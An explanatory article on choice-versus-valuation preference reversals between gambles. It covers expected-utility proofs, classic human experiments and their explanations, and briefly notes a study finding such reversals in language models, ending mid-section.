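# Choice-versus-valuation preference reversals in language models

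## What is a choice-versus-valuation preference reversal?

A choice-versus-valuation preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they turned down. Economists and psychologists use both choices and prices to measure what people want, and under the standard theory of rational choice the two should rank the gambles in the same order. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported these reversals in people in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. A preregistered 2026 study, *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, found them in large language models.

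We use one pair of gambles as the example throughout. The P-bet pays $4 with probability 8/9 and otherwise nothing. The $-bet pays $40 with probability 1/9 and otherwise nothing. The names go back to Lichtenstein and Slovic and refer to the P-bet's better probability of winning and the $-bet's bigger prize.

Researchers can measure which of two gambles a person prefers with a choice task or a valuation task. In a choice task, she sees both gambles and picks the one she would rather play. In a valuation task, she assigns a number to one gamble at a time. In the typical preference-reversal experiment that number is a sum of money, but *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) defines valuation broadly enough to include probabilities, such as the chance of winning $40 that would be exactly as good as the P-bet. Suppose a player picks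 the P-bet when she sees the two together, but later prices them separately at $3.50 for the P-bet and $6 for the $-bet. Her prices rank the bets in the opposite order from her choice.

### Why one utility function forbids it

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each prize times its probability, which is the average payout over many plays. It is $3.56 for the P-bet (8/9 × $4) and $4.44 for the $-bet (1/9 × $40). A player who cared only about the average would take the $-bet, but many sensible people would not, because it pays nothing eight times in nine.

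In expected utility theory, a utility function, u, assigns to each amount of money a number for how good that amount is to a particular person. The expected utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of those numbers, whereas its expected value is the probability-weighted average of the dollar amounts. The person chooses the gamble with the higher expected utility. If each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, she is risk-averse, meaning she prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value.

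The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that is exactly as good as the gamble. To find it, work out the expected utility and then look for the amount of money with that same utility. With the square root as the utility function, the zero outcomes drop out and the arithmetic is short:

- P-bet: expected utility 8/9 × √4 = 16/9, so the certainty equivalent is (16/9)², or about $3.16.
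- $-bet: expected utility 1/9 × √40 ≈ 0.703, so the certainty equivalent is 0.703², or about $0.49.

This player chooses the P-bet and also values it more. She is very cautious, though, since few people would sell a one-in-nine chance at $40 for fifty cents. A less curved utility function gives more typical values. Suppose utility is the prize raised to some power a, so that a = 0.5 is the square root and a = 1 is plain expected value. At a ≈ 0.903 the two bets are equally good, and both have a certainty equivalent of about $3.51. The player chooses the P-bet below that power and the $-bet above it, and in both cases she also places a higher value on the bet she chooses, so no value of a produces a reversal.

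Nor would a cleverer curve help. Write c(P) and c($) for the two certainty equivalents. The proof takes two lines:

1. By definition, u(c(P)) is the expected utility of the P-bet, and u(c($)) is the expected utility of the $-bet.
2. If she chooses the P-bet, its expected utility is higher, so u(c(P)) > u(c($)); and because u rises with money, c(P) > c($).

The same argument applies in reverse if she chooses the $-bet. It holds however risk-averse she is, but it assumes that she prefers more money to less, that the same function u determines both answers, and that the price she states is her certainty equivalent. Whether that last assumption is true depends partly on which price the experimenter asks for.

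### Selling prices and buying prices

The selling price of a gamble, or willingness to accept, is the least an owner would take to give it up. The buying price, or willingness to pay, is the most a non-owner would pay to get it. Even under expected utility, the two prices often differ.

Lewandowski (2014), in *Buying and selling price for risky lotteries and expected utility theory*, writes both definitions with the person's starting wealth, W, made explicit. For a gamble x, the selling price S and the buying price B solve these equations, where E stands for the probability-weighted average:

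- Selling: E u(W + x) = u(W + S)
- Buying: E u(W + x − B) = u(W)

Consider what the person is comparing in each case. An owner deciding whether to sell weighs "my wealth plus this gamble" against "my wealth plus a sure sum". In a choice task she weighs "my wealth plus the P-bet" against "my wealth plus the $-bet". The gamble enters both comparisons in the same form, so the two-line proof goes through with W added everywhere, and selling prices must follow choice. It holds at any level of wealth, provided that wealth stays the same between the questions. (If she plays the first gamble and wins before pricing the second, all bets are off.)

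A buyer, by contrast, pays B whether she wins or loses, so she faces the gamble with less wealth, W − B. Lewandowski notes that her buying and selling prices are equal if her attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on her wealth, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. But most people seem to become less cautious as they get richer, so paying for a gamble makes them slightly more cautious, which favours the P-bet.

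In Lewandowski's example, a $-bet pays $100 half the time, a P-bet pays $40 three times in four, and the person has a fairly risk-averse utility function, −1/W, where W is wealth. If her wealth is between $50 and $75, she chooses the $-bet but would pay more for the P-bet, which is consistent with expected utility theory. At $60, her selling prices are $27.27 for the $-bet and $25.71 for the P-bet, which match her choice, but her buying prices are $21.69 and $23.54, which rank the bets the other way.

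In practice, this leaves very little room for a mismatch unless wealth is small relative to the prizes. With a logarithmic utility function, the pair of $4 and $40 gambles can produce one only if wealth lies between about $64 and $67, and at $65 the buying prices differ by two cents. With wealth of $10,000, both kinds of price are close to expected value and both agree with choice. The mismatch is also in the opposite direction from that of the player at the start, because a person whose risk aversion falls with wealth may choose the $-bet and offer more for the P-bet.

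Selling prices are therefore the stricter test. Lichtenstein and Slovic noted in a footnote that utility theory rules out reversals with selling prices but permits some with buying prices. Lewandowski adds that a person who chooses the P-bet but has a higher selling price for the $-bet, and does so consistently over a range of wealth, can be led through a series of trades that is certain to lose her money. The same mismatch with buying prices does not expose her to this loss.

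### Four patterns, and the assumption behind them

One choice and two prices can combine in four ways, leaving aside equal prices.

| | Higher price on the P-bet | Higher price on the $-bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the P-bet | consistent | standard reversal |
| Chooses the $-bet | opposite reversal | consistent |

The player who chose the P-bet and then asked $3.50 for it and $6 for the $-bet made a standard reversal. She would have made an opposite reversal if she had chosen the $-bet and priced the P-bet higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic called the two "predicted" and "unpredicted" because they had a psychological reason to expect only the first.

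Expected utility theory rules out both standard and opposite reversals when valuations are selling prices. But people misread questions and change their minds, and Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, argues that some randomness of this sort is compatible with a person doing her best to get what she wants. On that view, a few inconsistent answers are only weak evidence against the theory. A pattern of many standard reversals and few opposite ones is stronger evidence.

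The comparison between choice and valuation rests on procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same ranking. Economists rarely stated this assumption before reversals were discovered. If the choice task and the valuation task both measure the same preferences, it should not matter which one an experimenter uses.

A reversal does not by itself prove that procedure invariance has failed, because the contradiction also depends on other assumptions. The player says the $-bet is as good as $6 and the P-bet is as good as $3.50, which implies that she prefers the $-bet, yet she chose the P-bet. This inference assumes that she prefers more money to less (monotonicity), that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C (transitivity), and that $6 and $3.50 are her true certainty equivalents. Braga argues that giving up any of these would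 remove the contradiction, but with different implications for rationality. A person with intransitive preferences departs from the textbook account but may still be pursuing consequences that she has evaluated. Braga holds that no theory of rational choice survives if her evaluation of the same consequences shifts with the form of the question.

Researchers who accept that procedure invariance fails still disagree about what that means. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe two interpretations. Researchers who study preference reversals have usually concluded that people have no stable preferences and construct preferences on the spot to suit the task. Economists who compare choices with price lists have tended to assume that the preferences exist and that at least one of the tasks measures them badly.

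### How to get an honest price

Experimenters can easily get honest choices by letting people play the gamble they pick. Honest prices are harder to get, because sellers know to ask for more than the least they would accept. A player who chose the other bet but overstated her price for the $-bet in this way could appear to reverse her preference when she was only bargaining.

Experimenters often deal with this with a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. The player owns the gamble and states her minimum selling price. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the gamble and receives the offer, not the price she named. If the offer is lower, she keeps the gamble and plays it. In one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, the experimenter drew the offer by spinning a roulette wheel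 and looking up the number in a table made for that gamble.

Her stated price decides only whether she sells, not how much she gets, so she gains nothing by naming a price above or below what the gamble is worth to her. For the square-root player, the P-bet is worth $3.16. If she asks for $3.80 and the offer drawn is $3.50, she keeps a gamble worth $3.16 to her when she could have had $3.50. If she asks for $2 and the offer is $2.50, she has to sell the gamble for less than it is worth to her. If she asks for $3.16, she gets whichever she values more, the offer or the gamble, whatever the draw. The spread of possible offers changes how much the whole game is worth to her but not her best answer, and Lichtenstein and Slovic took care to tell their subjects so.

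The guarantee has a gap that, by Braga's account, went unnoticed for more than a decade. Naming a price in this procedure amounts to picking a compound gamble, in which a random draw leads either to a sum of money or to a further gamble. The argument above considers each possible draw separately, which is legitimate for someone who obeys the independence axiom of expected utility theory, the rule that a preference between two gambles should not depend on parts they have in common. Someone who breaks this rule may do best to state a price other than her certainty equivalent, so her prices could disagree with her choices even though her preferences are transitive and the same in both tasks. The procedure works for an expected-utility maximiser, so a reversal under it is evidence against expected utility theory, but it does not by itself show which part of the theory is wrong.

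### Putting the question to a language model

A language model has no bank balance, and nobody pays it the $40. Each fact removes something from the human design.

The random-offer procedure gives sellers an incentive to name their true price only if real payment is involved. A prompt can describe the procedure in full, but a model that names too high a price loses nothing, because the sale is imaginary. The procedure therefore gives no reason to trust the model's prices.

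The model's lack of wealth simplifies matters in one way. In the experiment in *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, the model made the choice and gave each of the two selling prices in separate calls, with no memory from one to the next. No winnings could accumulate between questions, so a change in W can't explain a disagreement between the choice and the prices. The loophole for buyers doesn't apply either, because the prices were selling prices.

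The proof assumes that the person evaluates her final wealth, including whatever the gamble brings. Lewandowski also works through a version of expected utility that leaves out starting wealth and counts only gains and losses from the person's reference point. In this version, a seller who accepts $6 for a $-bet that would have won her $40 counts herself $34 down. If losses weigh more than equal gains, the prospect of such a loss raises her asking price, most of all for the gamble with the big prize, and the standard reversal becomes possible. For example, suppose a gain of x dollars has utility x to the power 0.88, and a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A player with these values chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, yet her minimum selling prices are $3.86 for the P-bet and $7.65 for the $-bet.

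For a model, only the wording of the prompt could set such a starting point. A selling-price question, unlike a plain choice question, implies that the model owns the gamble. This may be why one of the study's three prompt formats framed the choice in terms of ownership too. The remaining question is whether one utility function over the prizes, the same in every prompt, could produce both the model's choices and its prices. This is narrower than the question about people because it concerns stated answers rather than behaviour with money at stake.

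## What did experiments with people find?

In 1968, Lichtenstein and Slovic, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, noticed that people's choices between gambles mostly followed the chance of winning, while the prices they put on gambles they liked mostly followed the size of the prize. This led them to look for reversals. Given two gambles with roughly equal expected values, one with better odds and the other with a bigger prize, people should tend to choose the first but put a higher price on the second.

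### Three experiments in 1971

In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates saw 12 such pairs. In one pair, the P-bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the $-bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students picked a gamble from each pair, did about an hour of other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. They knew the gambles were imaginary and earned money only for taking part.

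The published figures cover six of the pairs, which had no gambles in common, and the other six gave almost the same results. The students chose the P-bet about half the time. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) always put the higher price on the $-bet after choosing the P-bet, while 144 (83%) never made the opposite reversal. Counting answers instead of people, the students reversed 83% of their P-bet choices but only 6% of their $-bet choices.

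The students' reversals don't seem to have come from indifference between the gambles. They had rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the ratings averaged 3.10 for P-bet choices that they went on to reverse and 3.06 for those that their prices matched. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, later replicated the standard pattern and found that people took longer over choices that conflicted with their prices, which suggests a little more hesitation.

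The second experiment used buying prices and a wider range of gambles, in 49 pairs. Again, none of the gambles were played. The 66 students reversed 51% of their P-bet choices and 27% of their $-bet choices, so the asymmetry remained but was much smaller. Buying seems to have lowered the prices people put on the $-bets. On average, sellers had asked for $3.56 more than a $-bet's expected value, while buyers offered 4 cents less. This is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, which allows a few mismatches between choices and buying prices but none between choices and selling prices.

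How often people reversed also depended on the sizes of the gambles' prizes and losses. The students chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet's possible loss was larger, and 34% of the time when the P-bet's was larger. Raising the $-bet's prize relative to the P-bet's had no visible effect on choices, but it led more students to price the $-bet above the P-bet. On one pair where the $-bet had both a large prize and a large possible loss, 40 of the 66 students made a standard reversal.

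Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their third experiment to make confused or careless answers less likely. They tested 14 male undergraduates one at a time, with long instructions, a roulette wheel and the random-offer procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The students played for points that converted to between 80 cents and $8. They answered each question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their first two answers before the third, which was binding. The students still reversed 56% of their P-bet choices, compared with 11% of their $-bet choices.

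One student showed the same reversal three times. Each time, he chose the P-bet, with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, over the $-bet, with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. But he always priced the P-bet at 400 points, and he priced the $-bet at 500, then 650, then 550. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, he answers "Yeah" when the experimenter asks whether he is satisfied with his bids and choices.

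They interviewed 11 of the 14 and pressed them to resolve the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave way only when the experimenter explained how someone could exploit them, and two refused to change anything. The exploitation, usually called a money pump, works as follows for the player who prices the $-bet at $6 and the P-bet at $3.50 but would rather play the P-bet:

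1. The experimenter sells her the $-bet for $6.
2. She swaps it for the P-bet, which she prefers.
3. The experimenter buys the P-bet from her for $3.50.

She now owns neither gamble, as at the start, but has $2.50 less, and the experimenter can begin again.

### A casino in Las Vegas

An experiment with fourteen students playing for a few dollars can't show what people do when they care about the money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972; journal version 1973) describes a version run on the balcony of the Four Queens casino, with a professional dealer as the experimenter. The 44 players who finished the game included a sheep rancher, an Air Force pilot, several college students and seven Las Vegas dealers. Each player bought 250 chips with their own money and chose how much each chip was worth. Nobody chose the $1 or $5 chips, and most games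 used 5-cent chips, though one player lost $82.75.

The results were much like those from the laboratory. Players chose the P-bet 229 times and then priced the $-bet higher in 185 of those cases (81%). They chose the $-bet 255 times and priced the P-bet higher in 25 of those (10%).

The casino game also included losing gambles, made by swapping the wins and losses in each favourable gamble. A losing P-bet carried a likely, modest loss, and a losing $-bet an unlikely, large one. The price was usually what a player would pay to avoid playing. If people base their prices on the largest sum at stake, they should offer too much to avoid the $-bet, and the usual reversal should switch direction. The results fit this prediction. In 85 of the 112 cases where players chose the losing $-bet (76%), they would have paid more to avoid it than to avoid the P-bet. In 46 of the 236 cases where they chose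 the losing P-bet (20%), they would have paid more to avoid the P-bet.

This helps to rule out a mundane explanation of the original effect, that people name high prices out of a bargaining habit or because they want to keep playing. Either motive would have worked against the reversal with losing gambles. However, the percentages make the evidence look cleaner than it is, because Lichtenstein and Slovic left out pairs in which a player gave one gamble a positive price and the other a negative one. This removed 182 of the 530 responses to losing pairs. The $-bet had the positive price in 134 of those, so including them would have weakened the result.

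### Two economists try to explain it away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott published their own experiments in 1979, designed, as they put it, "to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". Braga reviews what they tried. They thought the pattern might be an artefact of how the psychologists had run their studies, and they had several suspects:

- **Weak incentives.** Most subjects had gambled with imaginary money, and those who played for points didn't know what the points were worth. Grether and Plott paid one group a flat $7 and let another play for real dollars.
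- **Changing wealth.** Someone who plays every gamble gets richer or poorer along the way, which could alter her attitude to risk. In the group with real play, only one decision, picked at random at the end, counted.
- **Bargaining.** The words "minimum selling price" might set off a seller's habit of asking for too much. In a second experiment, some subjects instead named the exact sum that would leave them indifferent between the money and the gamble.

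None of this made the effect go away. When cases with equal prices for the two bets are excluded, the flat-fee group reversed 59% of their P-bet choices and 11% of their $-bet choices, while the group playing for real money reversed 73% and 13%. Rewording the price question made little difference. Grether and Plott conceded that the effect remained and that real money had even made it stronger.

In Braga, whether real money made reversals stronger depends on the choice of denominator. People playing for real money chose the P-bet in 36% of cases, compared with 49% without it, so a similar number of reversals made up a larger share of P-bet choices. As a share of all answers, standard reversals fell slightly, from 29% to 26%, and opposite ones rose from 6% to 8%. If answers are grouped by which bet was priced higher, and reversals are counted as a share of each group, the usual asymmetry disappears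 with real money. The safer conclusion is that payment did not remove standard reversals, which still outnumbered opposite ones by about three to one.

Sceptics kept looking for conditions that would eliminate reversals. In 1982 Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel multiplied the sums by 100 in play money, convertible into larger real earnings than Grether and Plott had offered. Standard reversals fell to 45% of P-bet choices, from 67% for the same pairs in the earlier study. The same year, Robert Reilly put each subject's $4 on the desk at the start so that losses would feel real. He also told some subjects the expected value of every gamble, which reduced reversals but left them common.

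### Practice and markets

Most people in these experiments priced each unfamiliar gamble only once. They might price more sensibly with practice, especially in a market where a bad price has consequences.

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people sell gambles in repeated auctions. In the main version, each member of a group of five submitted a secret asking price. Whoever asked least sold the gamble at the second-lowest price, and the other four played theirs. In the first round, standard reversals outnumbered opposite ones, as usual. By the fifth, standard reversals were much rarer and opposite ones more common, and the asymmetry was gone. People who priced gambles individually with the random-offer procedure still showed the asymmetry after five rounds, so repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the change.

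*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) offers another explanation for the auction result. The market price was the second-lowest of five asking prices, so it was lower than the typical one. If people who are unsure of a gamble's worth move their asking prices towards the last market price they saw, those prices will fall whether or not they have learned anything about their own preferences. Prices of $-bets can fall the most, because a wide range of values seems reasonable for a small chance of a large prize. This copying would therefore make reversals less common. Cox and Grether's data showed asking prices following earlier market prices.

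To avoid this, Loomes and colleagues set the market price at the median of the group's bids or asking prices, so that it had no built-in tendency to pull prices down. Their 175 students at the University of East Anglia traded in groups of five or seven, for six rounds per auction. The $-bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the P-bet an 81% chance of £4. To value each gamble, students indicated on a computer whether they would trade at £9, then at lower sums, until their answers determined a value. They chose between the two gambles once, at the end, and were paid according to one randomly selected decision.

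| Experiment (paid subjects) | Standard reversals, % of P-bet choices, first → last round | Opposite reversals, % of $-bet choices, first → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cox and Grether, second-price selling auction | 75 → 28 | 8 → 33 |
| Cox and Grether, individual pricing | 73 → 40 | 11 → 0 |
| Loomes and colleagues, median-price selling auction | 64 → 55 | 10 → 19 |
| Loomes and colleagues, median-price buying auction | 51 → 54 | 10 → 12 |

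With the median price, selling reversals became somewhat less lopsided but no less frequent overall, and buying reversals barely changed. The same six rounds reduced a different anomaly, the gap between what people ask for a gamble and what they offer for it. For the $-bet, the average gap fell from £1.46 to £0.53. So the students were learning something from the market, but it did little to make their prices consistent with their choices. Even in the last round, they priced the $-bet above its expected value on average, both as buyers and as sellers.

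The sample is also much larger than in the earlier auctions, where the last-round figure for individual pricing comes from only 20 choices. A weakness is that the students priced repeatedly but chose only once. Loomes and colleagues doubt that repeating the choice would have reduced standard reversals, because people in other experiments became more cautious as they made more choices, and a switch to the P-bet would have added to these reversals.

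Real money combined with financial experience may do more to reduce reversals. Braga describes a 1994 study in which Peter Bohm replaced gambles with a choice between delayed payments of 1,000 Swedish kronor after three months and 1,200 after fifteen. When finance students and bank staff answered hypothetically, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher value on the later one. When 32 finance students bid for real claims, that rate was 15%, and the rate of the opposite reversal, choosing the later payment but valuing the earlier one more, was 18%. The study doesn't show whether real payment would have been enough without the training in finance.

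### Trading against people who reverse

In a 1990 experiment, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu moved the money pump from interviews to real trades. For each pair of gambles, 83 people said which one they preferred and gave a "fair" price for each, knowing that they would have to honour any trade their answers implied. Whenever someone's prices contradicted their stated preference, the experimenters traded with them at a profit and asked again, until the answers agreed.

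Braga reports that 29 of the 83 participants reversed on the first pair and stopped after an average of 1.7 losing rounds. Only five of them reversed on the second pair and none on the third. The lesson also seems to carry over to other tasks. Loomes and colleagues cite work by Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren in which people who had only heard about money pumps through hypothetical examples also reversed less in later tasks.

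People can clearly learn to give consistent answers, but they may not have learned what the gambles are worth to them. Chu and Chu's subjects had no chance of playing the gambles, and any consistent set of answers would have protected them from arbitrage. Joyce Berg and colleagues had run a milder version in 1985, with one round of arbitrage between two full sets of questions. Reversals fell from 2.42 to 1.60 per person, compared with a drop from 1.89 to 1.68 among people who did not face arbitrage. We can infer little about everyday markets from these experiments, because shoppers rarely meet a trader who exploits their inconsistencies within minutes.

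### What to keep in mind when comparing models

Human reversal rates vary between experiments, so there is no single figure to compare a model with. In the one-off gambling experiments above, standard reversals ranged from 45% to 83% of P-bet choices, depending on the gambles, the kind of price and the payment. Many of the early gambles carried small losses, which strongly affected what people chose. The $4 and $40 gambles carry none, so a model's reversal rate on them would not be quite comparable with the rates for those early gambles, even if the percentages matched.

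Most of the subjects were students. The casino players were the main exception among the gambling studies, and were volunteers willing to spend one to four hours on the game.

The stakes were small, and people lost even less by being inconsistent. Glenn Harrison calculated in 1994 that reversals in Reilly's experiment cost people an average of 0.64 cents per decision, allowing for the low chance that any one decision would count. Braga objects that nobody can observe a person's true value for a gamble, so such figures are probably minimums, and the true cost could easily be several times higher. Even so, subjects had little to gain by thinking harder. The unpaid groups, which are the closest human counterparts to a model, had no money at stake.

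Finally, the same participants did both tasks, usually in a single session. They could remember their choices when they set prices, and in the third 1971 experiment the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers to the same question. A wish to look consistent would have reduced reversals. This doesn't apply to a model that receives each question in a separate call, because it can't see its earlier answers.

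## Why do people choose one gamble and price the other higher?

People make many more standard preference reversals than opposite ones, and an explanation has to account for this difference. Researchers have concentrated on four possibilities. People may weigh probabilities and prizes differently in the two tasks, their preferences may be circular, the payment procedure may lead them to misstate their prices, or they may find some gambles hard to compare with cash. Random variation in their answers could also contribute.

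### Different weights in different tasks

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people asked to price a gamble start from the prize, the sum of money already in the question, and lower it to allow for the chance of winning nothing. Turning a probability into dollars takes effort, so people don't lower the price enough.

As Braga points out, this should distort the price of the $-bet much more, because that price needs a larger adjustment. Suppose a player wants to price each bet at its expected value. She needs to lower the P-bet from $4 to $3.56 and the $-bet from $40 to $4.44. If she makes only 95% of each adjustment, she prices the P-bet at $3.58, two cents too high, and the $-bet at $6.22, $1.78 too high.

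This is an example of scale compatibility, the hypothesis that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as their answer. The price and the prize are both in dollars, so the prize gets extra weight when people price a gamble. A choice has no units, so neither the prize nor the probability gets extra weight for this reason.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, which first appeared in 1988, proposed a more general theory, in which the weight of each attribute depends on the task. A simple formula shows how this can produce a reversal. Give each gamble a score:

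score = w × ln(probability of winning) + ln(prize)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and w is the weight on probability. The P-bet scores higher than the $-bet when w × ln 8 is greater than ln 10, or when w is above about 1.11. A sure sum has a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so its score is the logarithm of the sum. The price that matches a gamble is therefore prize × (probability)^w.

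| Weight on probability | Sum that matches the P-bet | Sum that matches the $-bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | $3.43 | $2.30 |
| 0.9 | $3.60 | $5.54 |

A player who uses a weight of 1.3 when she chooses and 0.9 when she sets prices will pick the P-bet and then price the $-bet almost $2 higher. This kind of reversal happens whenever the weight is above 1.11 in choice and below 1.11 in pricing. If both weights are on the same side of 1.11, she prices the bet she chose higher, even if the weights differ. To choose the $-bet but price the P-bet higher, she would need a lower weight in choice than in pricing.

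The threshold of 1.11 is the reciprocal of the power of 0.903 from the expected-utility calculation, so the two are equivalent. In either task alone, the player looks like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, but her utility function differs between the tasks, which violates procedure invariance.

Scale compatibility is a reason for probability to count for less in pricing, and there may also be a reason for it to count for more in choice. Braga quotes a problem from the 1988 work about road safety in Israel, where traffic accidents were killing about 600 people a year. One programme would cut deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and another would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When people had to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the problem with one of the costs missing and filled in the figure that would make the two programmes equally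 attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% preferred the programme that saved more lives.

People give more weight to the more important attribute when they choose than when they fill in a matching value, which psychologists call the prominence effect. This may be because picking the option that is better on the main attribute is easy to do and defend, whereas setting a matching value requires an exchange rate between, say, lives and money. If the chance of winning is the main attribute of a gamble, the effect favours the P-bet in choices.

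For gambles and cash prices, prominence and scale compatibility imply the same reversal. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, separated them by using options for which money was the main attribute. In one problem, as Braga describes it, people compared a prize with more money to one with more days of paid holiday. Scale compatibility implies that people should favor the prize with more money more when they answer in money than when they choose, but they favored it more when choosing, as prominence implies.

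A later study by Gregory Fischer and colleagues, also in Braga's review, suggests that preferences depend on whether people are trying to tell two options apart or make them equal. When people chose directly between jobs that differed in salary and holidays, they picked the high-salary job 63% of the time. It won only 23% of the preferences inferred from the salaries they set to make the jobs equally attractive. The figure was 37% when people made a series of choices in which one salary kept moving towards the point of indifference. When a second experiment disguised the purpose of the series by mixing several together, people answered much as they did in ordinary choices (52% against 48%). Nobody in these studies received a job or a prize, so people had little reason to think hard.

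Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) collected data that contingent weighting could not fit, and they argue that the task changes how people combine probability and prize rather than how much weight they give each. Under some conditions, people seemed to add the two when they rated a gamble's attractiveness and multiply them when they priced it, using the same subjective values both times. This comparison was between ratings and prices, so it is less direct evidence about choices.

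### Preferences that run in a circle

A person with intransitive preferences could reverse even if she treated the two tasks the same way. Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1983, explains reversals this way. It assumes that people's satisfaction with an outcome depends partly on what they would have got from the option they turned down. For example, winning $4 feels worse if the other gamble would have paid $40.

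To apply this to the example, suppose one draw from nine numbered balls settles both gambles. The $-bet wins on ball 1, and the P-bet wins on balls 1 to 8. The player's utility is the square root of the money. She compares two options ball by ball and squares each gap in utility, so that large regrets count disproportionately. She then adds up the squares in each option's favour and picks the option with the larger total.

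- **P-bet against $-bet.** The $-bet is ahead on ball 1, which counts 18.7 in its favour. The P-bet is ahead on balls 2 to 8, which count 4 each, or 28 in all. She chooses the P-bet.
- **$-bet against $2.50 in cash.** The $-bet is ahead on ball 1, which counts 22.5. The cash is ahead on the other eight, which count 2.5 each, or 20 in all. She chooses the $-bet.
- **$2.50 in cash against P-bet.** The P-bet is slightly ahead on balls 1 to 8, for a total of 1.4. The cash is ahead on ball 9, which counts 2.5. She takes the cash.

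So she prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to $2.50, and $2.50 to the P-bet. If she prices each gamble at the sum she finds equally good, she asks $2.18 for the P-bet and $2.73 for the $-bet, which is a standard preference reversal. Procedure invariance holds because she applies the same rule in both tasks. Without the squaring, the rule would be ordinary expected utility and her preferences would not form a cycle.

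Regret theory can explain only modest reversals, however. Under the theory, anyone who prefers the P-bet to the $-bet must also prefer a sure $4 to the $-bet, because the sure $4 is at least as good as the P-bet whichever ball is drawn. So she can't price the $-bet above $4. The theory therefore can't explain the player who asks $6 for it, or the student in the third 1971 experiment whose price for the $-bet was always above the P-bet's prize. Braga notes that many real reversals involve prices this high.

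Still, people do sometimes have circular preferences. In experiments published in 1989 and 1991, Loomes, Sugden and Chris Starmer asked 576 people to choose among a P-bet, a $-bet and a sure sum. Across 1,856 sets of three choices, 13.9% formed the circle that regret theory allows and 2.9% formed the opposite one. A quirk of pricing can't explain these circles, because nobody was asked to set a price.

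One of these experiments also compared circles with reversals. Half of its 186 subjects made three choices each, while the other half priced the two gambles and chose between them. The researchers used the prices to infer how the second group would have chosen against the sure sum. The inferred choices produced about as many circles as the first group's choices, so there was no sign that the reversals needed a separate explanation.

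The experimenters' display seems to have contributed to the circular choices. It was a grid that lined up the outcomes of both gambles for each possible draw, which made it easy to see what one would have missed by choosing the other gamble. When Starmer and Sugden later showed each gamble on its own strip, circular choices became less common, though most still ran in the same direction. Many studies of preference reversal, including Grether and Plott's, showed gambles as pie charts, which make such comparisons no easier than the strips do.

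### A payment procedure that distorts prices

The random-offer procedure is reliable only for people who obey the independence axiom. In the 1980s, several economists built examples in which people who violate it, or a related axiom, appear to reverse their preferences. Braga gives a simple illustration.

A player owns a gamble that is worth £2.50 to her, and the offer will be a whole number of pounds from £1 to £5. If she names £3, she keeps the gamble two times in five and otherwise receives £3, £4 or £5. If she names £4, the only difference is that she keeps the gamble when the offer is £3. Since £3 is better than the gamble, she should name £3. But this conclusion assumes the independence axiom, which requires that her preference between £3 and the gamble not depend on what she gets at the other offers. Without the axiom, she may prefer to name £4.

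Edi Karni and Zvi Safra constructed an example in 1987. The P-bet wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1, and the $-bet wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their imaginary player values the P-bet at $3.07 and the $-bet at $3.04, so she chooses the P-bet. But under the procedure, she does best by stating a price of $3.43 for the P-bet and $4.33 for the $-bet.

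Charles Holt had made a broader argument the year before. Many experiments pay for one randomly selected decision, so a person may see all her answers as parts of one large gamble. If she breaks the independence axiom, each answer can then depend on the others, and none of them necessarily shows what she thinks of a gamble by itself. Braga points out that if Karni and Safra's player sees the experiment this way, she chooses the $-bet but prices the P-bet higher, at $4.00 against $3.24 for the $-bet. People rarely make this opposite reversal.

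In 1988, Uzi Segal kept the independence axiom and dropped the reduction axiom, the rule that only a gamble's final probabilities matter, not its number of stages. In his example, a player values the P-bet at $3.86 and the $-bet at $3.85, but prices them at $3.82 and $3.85. These prices differ by three cents, while the average gap among reversals in the experiment by Joyce Berg and colleagues was between $1.77 and $4.79, depending on the group and the round.

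These examples show that the procedure can go wrong, but they don't explain why reversals appear without it, as they did in the first 1971 experiment. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) describes a paid experiment from 1989 that also avoided random offers. James Cox and Seth Epstein had people value both gambles in a pair, play the one they valued more and sell the other for a flat fee, and people still reversed their preferences.

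### A test that sorts the reversals

*The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) presents an experiment that could distinguish between several of these explanations. Braga describes the design.

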